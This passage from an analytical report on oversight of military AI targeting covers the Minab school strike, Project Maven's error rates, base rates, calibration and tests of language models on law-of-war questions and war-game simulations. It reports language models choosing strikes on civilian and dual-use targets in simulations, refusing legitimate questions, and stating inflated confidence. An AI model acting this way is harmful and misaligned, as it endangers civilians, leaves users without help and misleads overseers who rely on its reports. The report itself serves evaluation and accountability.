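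The risk to secrecy is more serious, because an enemy who obtained a full log would learn which sensors the force has, what it is looking for and how its analysts react. The force can keep the entries on its classified network and give the overseer only the fingerprints for routine checks, but anyone who investigates an error needs clearance to read the entries.

Units in the field may have no connection for days, or may stay silent so that the enemy can't locate their radios. Their computers can store entries and upload them later. A fingerprint is only 32 bytes, so a unit could send one in a very short transmission. If the computer is then destroyed, the entries are lost, but the overseer still knows that they existed.

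### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The missile was almost certainly American. An analysis in Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent Revolutionary Guards naval base that day, and notes that only the United States is known to operate Tomahawks in this war. According to Shalev, Admiral Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

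The school building once belonged to the base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) identified separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows people standing in front of the school.

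The American target records did not reflect these changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes how an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and later reviewers of the site never updated the entry. In a July letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target."

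The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area were already there, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Somebody must also have overlooked the changes or never compared the image with an earlier one.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency began work on a replacement eight years ago, according to Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). Palantir, which wants to sell the agency a commercial system, says the new one is unreliable.

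A link between the two systems might have saved the school, but it would not have been a complete remedy, because the strike planners reportedly had warnings already. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the platform on which the military develops targets. All of this rests on unnamed sources. If they are right, the platform flagged the old data but allowed commanders to proceed. A stricter system would block any target with old evidence until a named person had rechecked the evidence or signed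 a reason for going ahead.

Re-checking sites every year need not be very expensive. At two hours per site, about 15 full-time analysts could re-check 13,000 sites annually. Finding those analysts may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field and that by 2017 there were barely any people to fill the posts.

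### Did AI have any part in the strike?

An AI model is unlikely to have mistaken the school for a military building, though the Pentagon has not published a finding either way. The building was part of the base before the fence went up, so the military label probably predates Project Maven, which began in 2017. The New York Times reported in March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

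Former officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it could have compared satellite images or found the school through an internet search. This is plausible for software designed to make those checks, but software that ranks sites from the target database would have used the old label.

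AI could therefore have contributed without making the original error. Maven may have ranked the site, matched a weapon to it, or helped to produce targets faster than people could check them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that media reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". An article in Lawfare argues that bad data in a target-selection system likely led to the strike. Neither identifies a Maven output that led anyone to approve the school as a target. There is much stronger evidence for stale data and human failures than for a role for AI, which remains possible but unproven.

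### Which records would settle the question?

| Question | Record needed | What would point to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled the building as military? | Edit history of the database entry | A model wrote or renewed the label |
| How did it get on the first day's list? | Earlier target lists and Maven's nomination log | It was on no list until Maven nominated it |
| What did reviewers see? | Saved screens, with image dates and alerts | A ranking or summary left out the warning |
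| Who dismissed the alerts, and how quickly? | Log of users, times and reasons | Reviewers cited Maven's output as their reason |
| Did anyone run software to detect changes? | Requests and model outputs | The software reported no change |

If Maven did rank the site, investigators could also restore the software and data as they were on 28 February, correct the school's entry and run the ranking again. The result would show whether the old label put the school on the list.

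Few people can see whatever records exist. Lawmakers said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for the full report and an unclassified version. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, it was still unreleased on 26 November.

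After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews the full body of imagery and other intelligence, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official told Cohen that the outside investigation was meant to replace the agency's review and that the two could not run at once, but one of the sources disagreed. The agency's last such review, of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost the job.

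Central Command has restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources pointed out that the information could help commanders who are still striking Iran avoid the same mistakes.

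## How should errors be measured by target type, population and environment?

A programme can count its model's errors once it can trace nominations to later findings about what was there. In the earlier launcher example, accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) was 99.4 percent even though a third of the nominations were wrong.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a model is right on 97 percent of 9,500 test images taken in clear weather and 40 percent of 500 test images that show snow. Its overall accuracy is 94 percent. If the force then moves the same model to a theatre where half the images show snow, accuracy drops to 68.5 percent. The overall figure was a poor guide to this drop because snow made up only 5 percent of the test images, although those images produced just over half of the errors.

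With separate figures for clear weather and snow, a commander can estimate accuracy in any theatre by weighting each figure by the share of images expected in those conditions. A single figure also makes suppliers hard to compare. A rival model that scores 98 percent in clear weather and 45 percent in snow is better in both conditions, but its maker would report only 71.5 percent after a test with equal numbers of clear-weather and snow images.

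### Published figures from the Air Force and Maven

The US Air Force saw a large drop in accuracy in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

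The 90 percent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not its measured accuracy, and the article gives no accuracy figure for the first set of data. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result does not show which change made the program perform worse. They would have had to test all eight combinations of the old and new settings to find out.

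The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its score fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, repeats these figures.

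The article does not mention snow, which was a known weakness. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Manson's book, Manson said that the models that proved of little use in Ukraine in early 2022 had not been adapted to snow or tanks.

These figures would be more useful if the article also gave the analysts' score in bad weather. If analysts also fell below 30 percent, switching the software off in bad weather would not improve accuracy. If they stayed near 84 percent, the statement of use limits should exclude using the software in bad weather. The Air Force and Maven results show how far accuracy can fall between conditions, but they are too old to show how well today's models perform.

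Some later accounts describe failures without giving error rates. Manson said in March 2026 that the military had retrained Maven's models to recognise Chinese warships from drones, and that the models sometimes succeeded in a summer 2025 demonstration. But Manson said target recognition on the drones had not been successful overall, partly because the models arrived late and were hard to fit to many types of drone.

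In a 2025 Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all the plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes some options in this series of tests as bad or nonsensical. A fairer comparison would count workable plans per hour. If one plan in four worked, the speed advantage would fall from about 400 times to about 100, and the staff would still need time to identify the workable plans.

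Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined strike results rather than test scores and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after the military introduced Maven there, though policy changes also contributed to the rise, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. Death tolls are a poor measure of a model's errors because more strikes usually cause more deaths, even if the share of wrong targets stays the same. To separate Maven's errors from the effect of more strikes, an investigator would need to know which strikes began with a Maven detection and what each one hit.

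### Base rates

The base rate is the share of objects in an area that are targets. When it is low, most nominations can be wrong, as they were in the district with only 10 launchers. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. A model with 90 percent recall finds 90 of them. If it also nominates 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects, it adds 495 false positives, so only 90 of its 585 nominations, or about 15 percent, are targets.

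On a test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects, the same model would have a precision of 95 percent. The programme should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-targets that the model nominates, and combine them with an estimate of the base rate in the theatre:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

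The false-positive rate would have to drop from 5 percent to 0.1 percent for nine out of ten nominations in this area to be right. Few developers could promise a fiftyfold improvement, so a force may prefer to require confirmation from a second sensor. If that sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, 81 targets and about 25 other objects will pass both checks. Precision rises to 77 percent, though the force misses nine more targets. But if both sensors misclassify grain trailers as rocket launchers, the second one will remove few of the false positives. Testers should run both on the same objects and count the errors they share.

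The false-positive rate also depends on which non-targets are present. If one non-target in ten is a grain trailer and the rest are cars, an overall rate of 5 percent could combine a rate of 1 percent for cars with 41 percent for trailers. If the share of trailers rose to three in ten at harvest time, the overall rate would rise to 13 percent and precision would fall below 7 percent.

Error measurement should also account for volume. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If 1 percent were wrong at either volume, wrong targets would rise from 10 a day to 50, and the same number of analysts would have a fifth of the time to check each target.

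### Choosing the groups

Testers should report a separate figure for each group where they have reason to expect more errors or where an error would do unusual harm. They should choose the groups before seeing any results, because choosing afterwards would let them hide a bad result by merging it with a good one.

| Basis for groups | Why errors may differ | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Some civilian objects look like targets | Rocket launchers, grain trailers, combine harvesters |
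| Region | Vehicles, roofs and roads vary | Two farming provinces with different makes of tractor |
| Season | The background changes | Bare fields, standing crops, snow |
| Sensor | Resolution and angle change an object's outline | Colour or thermal camera, oblique or overhead view |
| Urban density | Buildings hide parts of objects | Open country, villages, city streets |
| Signs of civilian status | The model may have learned to ignore them | Ambulance markings, playgrounds, people carrying farm tools |

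The last row is the easiest to neglect, because developers tend to organise a test around what they want the model to find. Shabibi describes an October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

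In an ordinary computer-vision test, this detection would probably count as a success, because there was a vehicle on the road. Testers should therefore score each result twice, once for whether the label was right and once for whether the object was a lawful target, according to the best later evidence. The second score measures how often correct labels draw attention to the wrong people. The test set for a model that will support night raids should also include plenty of civilian traffic at night.

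For models that detect people, errors should be measured separately by age, dress and occupation. A farm worker with a hoe on one shoulder may look much like a fighter with a rifle, and an average error rate for all pedestrians would hide such mistakes if most pedestrians carried nothing.

The number of combinations grows quickly, and the earlier example had 144 without counting object classes. When a combination has been tested only a few times, statisticians can fit a model that estimates its error rate from related combinations. This works if snow degrades every sensor's performance about equally, but the estimate can be badly wrong if one camera fails only in snow. The report to the overseer should mark which figures were estimated this way, and testers should test some of those combinations directly.

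### Weighting errors by harm

A count of errors gives the same weight to wrongly nominating an empty shed as to wrongly nominating a full minibus. Suppose two versions of a model process the same 1,000 non-targets. Version A nominates 30 empty sheds and one minibus with ten people on board. Version B nominates five empty sheds and six such minibuses. Version B makes fewer errors (11 rather than 31) but puts more people at risk (60 rather than ten).

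The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, treats the two as equally important, whereas commanders rarely do. It says testers should find out what users need, and warns that a wrong metric "can be more harmful than using no metric at all".

One remedy is to weight each wrong nomination by the number of civilians likely to be present. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, derived such weights by averaging the civilian deaths in three historical strikes on each type of target. This gave a bridge a weight of 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. Because each weight is based on only three strikes, one exceptional strike can change it considerably. Drinkall offers the weights only for comparing models.

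Adding up weighted errors also lets a programme offset a tendency to nominate hospitals by nominating fewer bridges, since 42 bridges equal one hospital on Drinkall's scale. An overseer can prevent this by setting a limit for each protected group as well as for the total.

Missed targets cause harm too, since a missile battery that the model fails to detect may kill the force's own soldiers or people in a city it is defending. The programme should report this harm separately from the harm of false positives. Commanders can then see how lowering the score required for a nomination would reduce one harm and increase the other. Before the test, they should agree with their lawyers and the overseer on how much weight to give each harm, because they may be tempted to change the weights if the model they favour scores worse than a rival.

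### How many trials does each group need?

Suppose an overseer wants evidence that a model misses fewer than 1 percent of launchers in snow. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of testing *n* launchers without a miss would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 299, so 299 trials without a miss show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. The programme needs 5,980 trials to show this for each of 20 separate conditions.

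If the model misses one launcher, the same conclusion requires 473 trials, and if it misses two, 628. Even a model with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 percent chance of passing the zero-error test of 299 trials. A programme that expects a few misses should plan a larger test and state beforehand how many it will accept.

Even 5,980 trials do not give 95 percent confidence in all 20 conditions together. A model with a miss rate of 1 percent in every condition would have a 5 percent chance of passing each test, and would probably pass at least one of the 20. To be 95 percent sure that no condition with that miss rate passes, the overseer needs 597 trials per condition, or 11,940 in total.

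These numbers assume that the trials are independent, but vehicles filmed on the same flight share the same light, camera and often the same road. Test report 14 for Fieldglass, the invented vehicle-recognition aid, covers 2,600 vehicles on 58 flights, or about 45 per flight. Statisticians correct for such clusters with this formula, where *m* is the number of vehicles per flight and *r* measures how strongly errors on the same flight go together:

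effective sample = actual sample / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.2, the 2,600 vehicles provide only as much evidence as about 266 independent ones, too few to support a claim of 1 percent in even one condition. Spreading the same number of labels over more flights would give better evidence.

The overseer can save effort by setting different limits for different errors. It takes 29 trials without an error to show that the miss rate is below 10 percent, but 2,995 to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, the level that the earlier example required. The false-positive trials need ordinary cars and tractors, which are much easier to film than enemy launchers.

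### Rare cases and simulation

Random sampling is a poor way to test a model on rare objects. In a district where one vehicle in 5,000 is an ambulance, a sample of 5,980 vehicles would probably contain one or two. Testers have to seek out ambulances or stage scenes with borrowed ones, then weight the results by the true share of ambulances when they calculate an overall error rate. They also need many different ambulances, because filming the same one 299 times would mainly show how the model performs on that vehicle.

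Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, on why military models are often brittle, meaning they fail outside a narrow set of conditions. A developer of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but armed forces cannot get hold of an enemy's newest launcher to photograph it. They may have thousands of overhead images of a weapon and very few from any other angle. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images.

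A simulator can place a launcher in snow, in fog or half behind a barn within minutes. But it may draw the edges of the snow too cleanly, or omit the dirt on the lens that confuses the model in real life. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that additional testing may be needed to show that synthetic data represent the real world. One way to test this is to recreate several hundred real images in the simulator, including some that the model got wrong. If the model gets different images wrong in the simulated set than in the real one, simulated error rates are not a substitute for real ones.

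This check requires real images, so it cannot validate the simulator for conditions where none exist, which is where simulation is needed most. Testers should also avoid a simulator that the developers used for training, since the model may have learned patterns specific to that simulator. Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Testers can use a failure in simulated fog to decide what to film next, but even if the model succeeds there, they still need to test it on at least some real fog before anyone approves it.

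### Groups that nobody thought to define

Before the strike on Minab, few testers would have thought to define a group for buildings whose use had changed since the last review. No list of groups will ever be complete, so the programme also needs a way to find unlisted groups with high error rates.

The most useful step is to have people examine individual errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 3 percent of images overall, but on 60 percent of images showing vehicles under washing lines, which make up 1 percent of the test set. Those images add only 0.6 points to the overall error rate, which is easy to miss, but they account for a fifth of all errors. A reviewer who looks at 50 errors chosen at random would expect about ten to show vehicles under washing lines.

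Software can speed this up by sorting the errors into visually similar clusters, a technique called slice discovery. But it can suggest groups that make no sense to a human or patterns that are pure chance. Testers who compare 100 arbitrary groups with the average should expect about five to look significantly worse even if none is. They should therefore confirm each new group on fresh images before changing the use limits.

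These methods work only on errors that somebody has recognised. If the labellers also mistook the washing lines for camouflage netting, the model's answers will look correct. Reviewers from the region could help, since they may recognise a beekeeper's trailer or a wedding convoy that a foreign analyst would not.

### What do tests of language models measure?

Testers of a general-purpose model can use the same methods, but they first have to decide what counts as an error. One approach is to ask questions with known answers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 519 multiple-choice questions about the US military's Law of War manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions from the exact text of the rules, and people checked them. The questions cover 12 categories, such as proportionality, treatment of detainees and accurate reporting.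 Each offers three answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent.

The paper reports 21 models, but its results table lists 20. Average accuracy ranges from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Scores were lower and more variable in categories that involve moral judgment and the treatment of detainees. Johns and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, because refusing a legitimate question leaves the user without help. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions. DeepSeek R1 refused seven questions, but the text describes these refusals as spread over nine categories, which is possible only if some questions belong to more than one category.

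The 519 questions fall into 12 categories, with an average of only 43 in each. A model could answer all 43 correctly and still have a true error rate of almost 7 percent in that category. The questions also mostly test whether a model can recognise a rule. In one example, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A model can answer this correctly and still estimate the number of civilians badly. Johns and colleagues accept that a high score shows competence on structured questions and is not evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

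Drinkall tested what models do when they have to choose. In each simulation, six fictional countries in an air war were all played by copies of one model. Each country chose three actions per turn for 14 turns from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as power stations and ports, serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

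| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Each simulation has 252 actions (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4 percent of its actions, but in two-thirds of its simulations. The second figure is probably more relevant to a commander who would use the model throughout a long campaign. Civilian and dual-use strikes also became more harmful over time, with their average weight on Drinkall's scale rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test made up of single questions could not have revealed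 this increase.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It chose the right rule in 95 percent of the questions, but attacked civilian targets in a third of the simulations. The tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a good score on the questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the simulations.

Drinkall also looked for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Region had no significant effect on the number of civilian strikes, but it had some effect on dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 ordered 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 ordered 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed a similar difference, but it was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

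These results do not rule out regional bias in civilian strikes, because each model ran only ten simulations in each region. Even if a model attacked no civilian target in ten runs, its true rate could be as high as 26 percent. The countries also did not have real names, so the experiment could not detect bias against a particular nation or religion. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and there were no human players for comparison. The models played governments, whereas a decision-support system advises a person who can reject its suggestions.

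All the models in both studies are now old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, LLaMA-3.1 from July 2024 and Gemini-2.5 from early 2025. The newest model in ARMOR 2025, Ministral 14B, came out in December 2025. A force that wants to use a current model should rerun the tests and ignore the old scores.

The oversight body should test the model on the task it plans to approve. If analysts will use a language model to rank intelligence reports, testers can prepare 500 pairs of reports that are identical except for the name of the region. Suppose the model gives both reports the same priority in 460 pairs, ranks the one from region A higher in 30, and ranks the one from region B higher in ten. A 30-to-10 split would rarely occur by chance, so the testers would have good evidence of bias without having to agree on the correct priority for any report.

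## Are the model's confidence scores true, and do operators use them well?

The experimental Air Force program that was right perhaps 25 percent of the time gave its answers 90 percent confidence. Unlike an error rate, which covers a whole test, a confidence score applies to a single nomination, so it can help an analyst decide which nominations to check first and how long to spend on them. It can do this only if the score is accurate and the analyst uses it sensibly.

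### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of nominations marked with 70 percent confidence prove right. To test this, an overseer sorts nominations with known outcomes into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

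Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of nominations in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model gives 1,000 nominations a confidence score of 90 percent, and 700 of them are correct. It gives another 1,000 a score of 60 percent, and 600 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. An operator who trusts the scores would expect 100 errors in the first bin, but there are 300. The average of 0.10 understates the problem for a commander who acts only on nominations scored at 90 percent, so the overseer should ask for the figures for each bin.

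The result also depends on where the testers draw the bins. If a model gives half its nominations a confidence of 90 percent and the other half 50 percent, and 70 percent of each half are correct, a single wide bin gives an ECE of zero because the two errors cancel out. Bins with too few nominations exaggerate the error. With only ten nominations in the 90 percent bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy would average about 7 points by chance, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Measuring accuracy in that bin to within 3 points takes nearly 400 nominations.

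The Brier score avoids bins altogether:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A lower score is better. The model in the first example scores 0.245, and would have scored 0.225 if it had given its first thousand nominations a confidence of 70 percent. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because a developer cannot expect to improve the score by exaggerating or understating confidence.

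A calibrated model can still be useless. If 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are rocket launchers, a program that gives every vehicle a 1 percent chance of being a launcher has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score of 0.0099 looks very good, but the program doesn't help anyone find a launcher. The overseer should therefore compare a model's Brier score with that of a program like this one, and test separately whether the model ranks targets above other objects. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counting as half. This program has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1.

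A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one group. Suppose that it gives 1,000 nominations a confidence score of 80 percent, and that 900 are in open country and 100 in towns. If 756 of the first group and 44 of the second are right, the total is 800, which matches the score, although more than half of the nominations in towns are wrong. The programme should draw a separate reliability diagram for each group whose errors it reports.

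### Recalibration, conformal prediction and abstention

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and that a simple repair, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a positive constant T before the network converts them into probabilities (*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, 2023). A value above 1 makes the model less confident. Developers choose T on data held out from training, and the change does not affect accuracy, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

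A single constant T cannot correct every pattern of error. For the model in the first example, the best T is about 2.4, which lowers 90 percent to 71 percent but also lowers 60 percent, which was already accurate, to 54 percent. A table that replaces 90 with 70 and leaves 60 unchanged would work better, though it needs enough held-out cases for every entry. Neither method adds information about individual targets, so the first thousand nominations still contain 300 errors and the new score does not help the analyst identify them.

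Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that will contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 percent. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The programme sets aside 999 vehicles of known type that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each vehicle, it records how much confidence the model gave to the correct label.
3. It ranks the 999 figures from highest to lowest and notes the 900th, which might be 15 percent.
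4. For each new vehicle, the software lists every label to which the model gives at least 15 percent.

If the new vehicle is like a random draw from the same collection, the figure for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It will be in the first 900 places 90 percent of the time, so the correct label will be on the list equally often. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists. Suppose the model gives a vehicle 55 percent for launcher, 30 percent for grain trailer, 10 percent for lorry and 5 percent for bus. The analyst sees "launcher or grain trailer", which is a clearer warning than "launcher, 55 percent".

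The 90 percent guarantee is an average across all vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is in a town, coverage could be 95 percent in open country and 45 percent in towns. Nor does the guarantee mean that 90 percent of nominations are right. Among 10,000 vehicles, it allows 1,000 wrong lists. If 100 of those lists contain only "launcher" for an ordinary vehicle, and the area has only 100 real launchers, at least half of the launcher-only lists are wrong. A programme can set separate thresholds for each region and type of vehicle, but it still has to measure precision.

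Software that can abstain makes no nomination when its confidence is below a threshold and leaves the case to an analyst. The programme should set the threshold from measured errors rather than from the scores. A commander who would accept 10 percent errors and therefore set the threshold at 90 percent would get 30 percent errors with the model in the first example. Abstention also takes analysts' time, since 300 abstentions a day at five minutes each would require 25 hours of work.

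All three methods rely on future data resembling past data in some respect:

| Method | Assumption about future data | What happens under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Nominations with a given raw score will be right as often as in the held-out data | The corrected scores become wrong again |
| Conformal prediction | New cases are like random draws from the same source as the held-out cases | The lists omit the right label more often than promised, without any warning |
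| Abstention | The model will still tend to give low scores to the cases it gets wrong | Unfamiliar objects with high scores pass the threshold |

Scores can become wrong even if the model recognises each type of vehicle as well as before. In the earlier launcher example, a score of 67 percent on every nomination would have been perfectly calibrated in the first area, but far too high in the district where launchers were ten times rarer. When only the base rate has changed, and analysts have a good estimate of the new one, they can correct the score:

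new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The old odds were 2:1. The base-rate odds fell from 1:99 to 1:999, a factor of about 10, so the new odds are about 0.2:1, a probability of about 17 percent. No such formula corrects for snow or a new kind of camouflage, so the programme would have to collect and label new examples.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) says that techniques for measuring uncertainty are routinely absent from AI systems. It also points to uncertainty in the inputs. Software that ignores how reliable each input is will cope badly when a doubtful report contradicts a solid one, whatever confidence score it attaches to the result.

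### How well do language models state their own confidence?

An analyst can ask a language model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. The paper promotes a rival type of model, which is a reason to stress this weakness. The accuracy of the stated percentages has to be measured, and results from 2026 vary widely.

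ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability each time. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 percent would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

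Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, came last with 0.367. Its stated confidence was either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent for nearly all its answers. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation.

The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 and answered 70.5 percent of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about the same with 82.7 percent accuracy, so the volunteer was probably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One person is too few to show how people in general would compare.

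Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a stronger model on much harder problems. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 percent, which would mean about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3 percent, with computer-checked proofs. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50 percent every time.

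The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with five of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, some on related problems. They suggest that a user could have used the scores to decide what to try first, but not to predict how often the model would succeed.

The model chose its own problems, which probably made the overconfidence worse. Anyone who picks the cases with the highest estimates will pick many whose estimates are too high. A target list is selected the same way, because it contains the objects the software scored highest. Testers should therefore measure calibration on the objects a model nominates as targets, since it may be well calibrated across all vehicles but overconfident about those few.

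Small models may do even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. A unit without a reliable connection might have to depend on a model of about that size, because it can run on a good laptop.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the output to match this signal made the stated confidence considerably more accurate. The method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial suppliers rarely give. An armed force without that access can instead estimate confidence by asking the same question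 many times and checking how often the answers agree, though this takes longer and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Language models are also unreliable at abstaining. In the *ConfidenceBench* test, most refusals were on questions about the wording of books, and most of those were due to copyright rather than doubt. A programme should therefore not treat a refusal as a sign of uncertainty, or an answer as a sign of confidence. It should build a table for each approved use, showing how often answers were right at each level of stated confidence.

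### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

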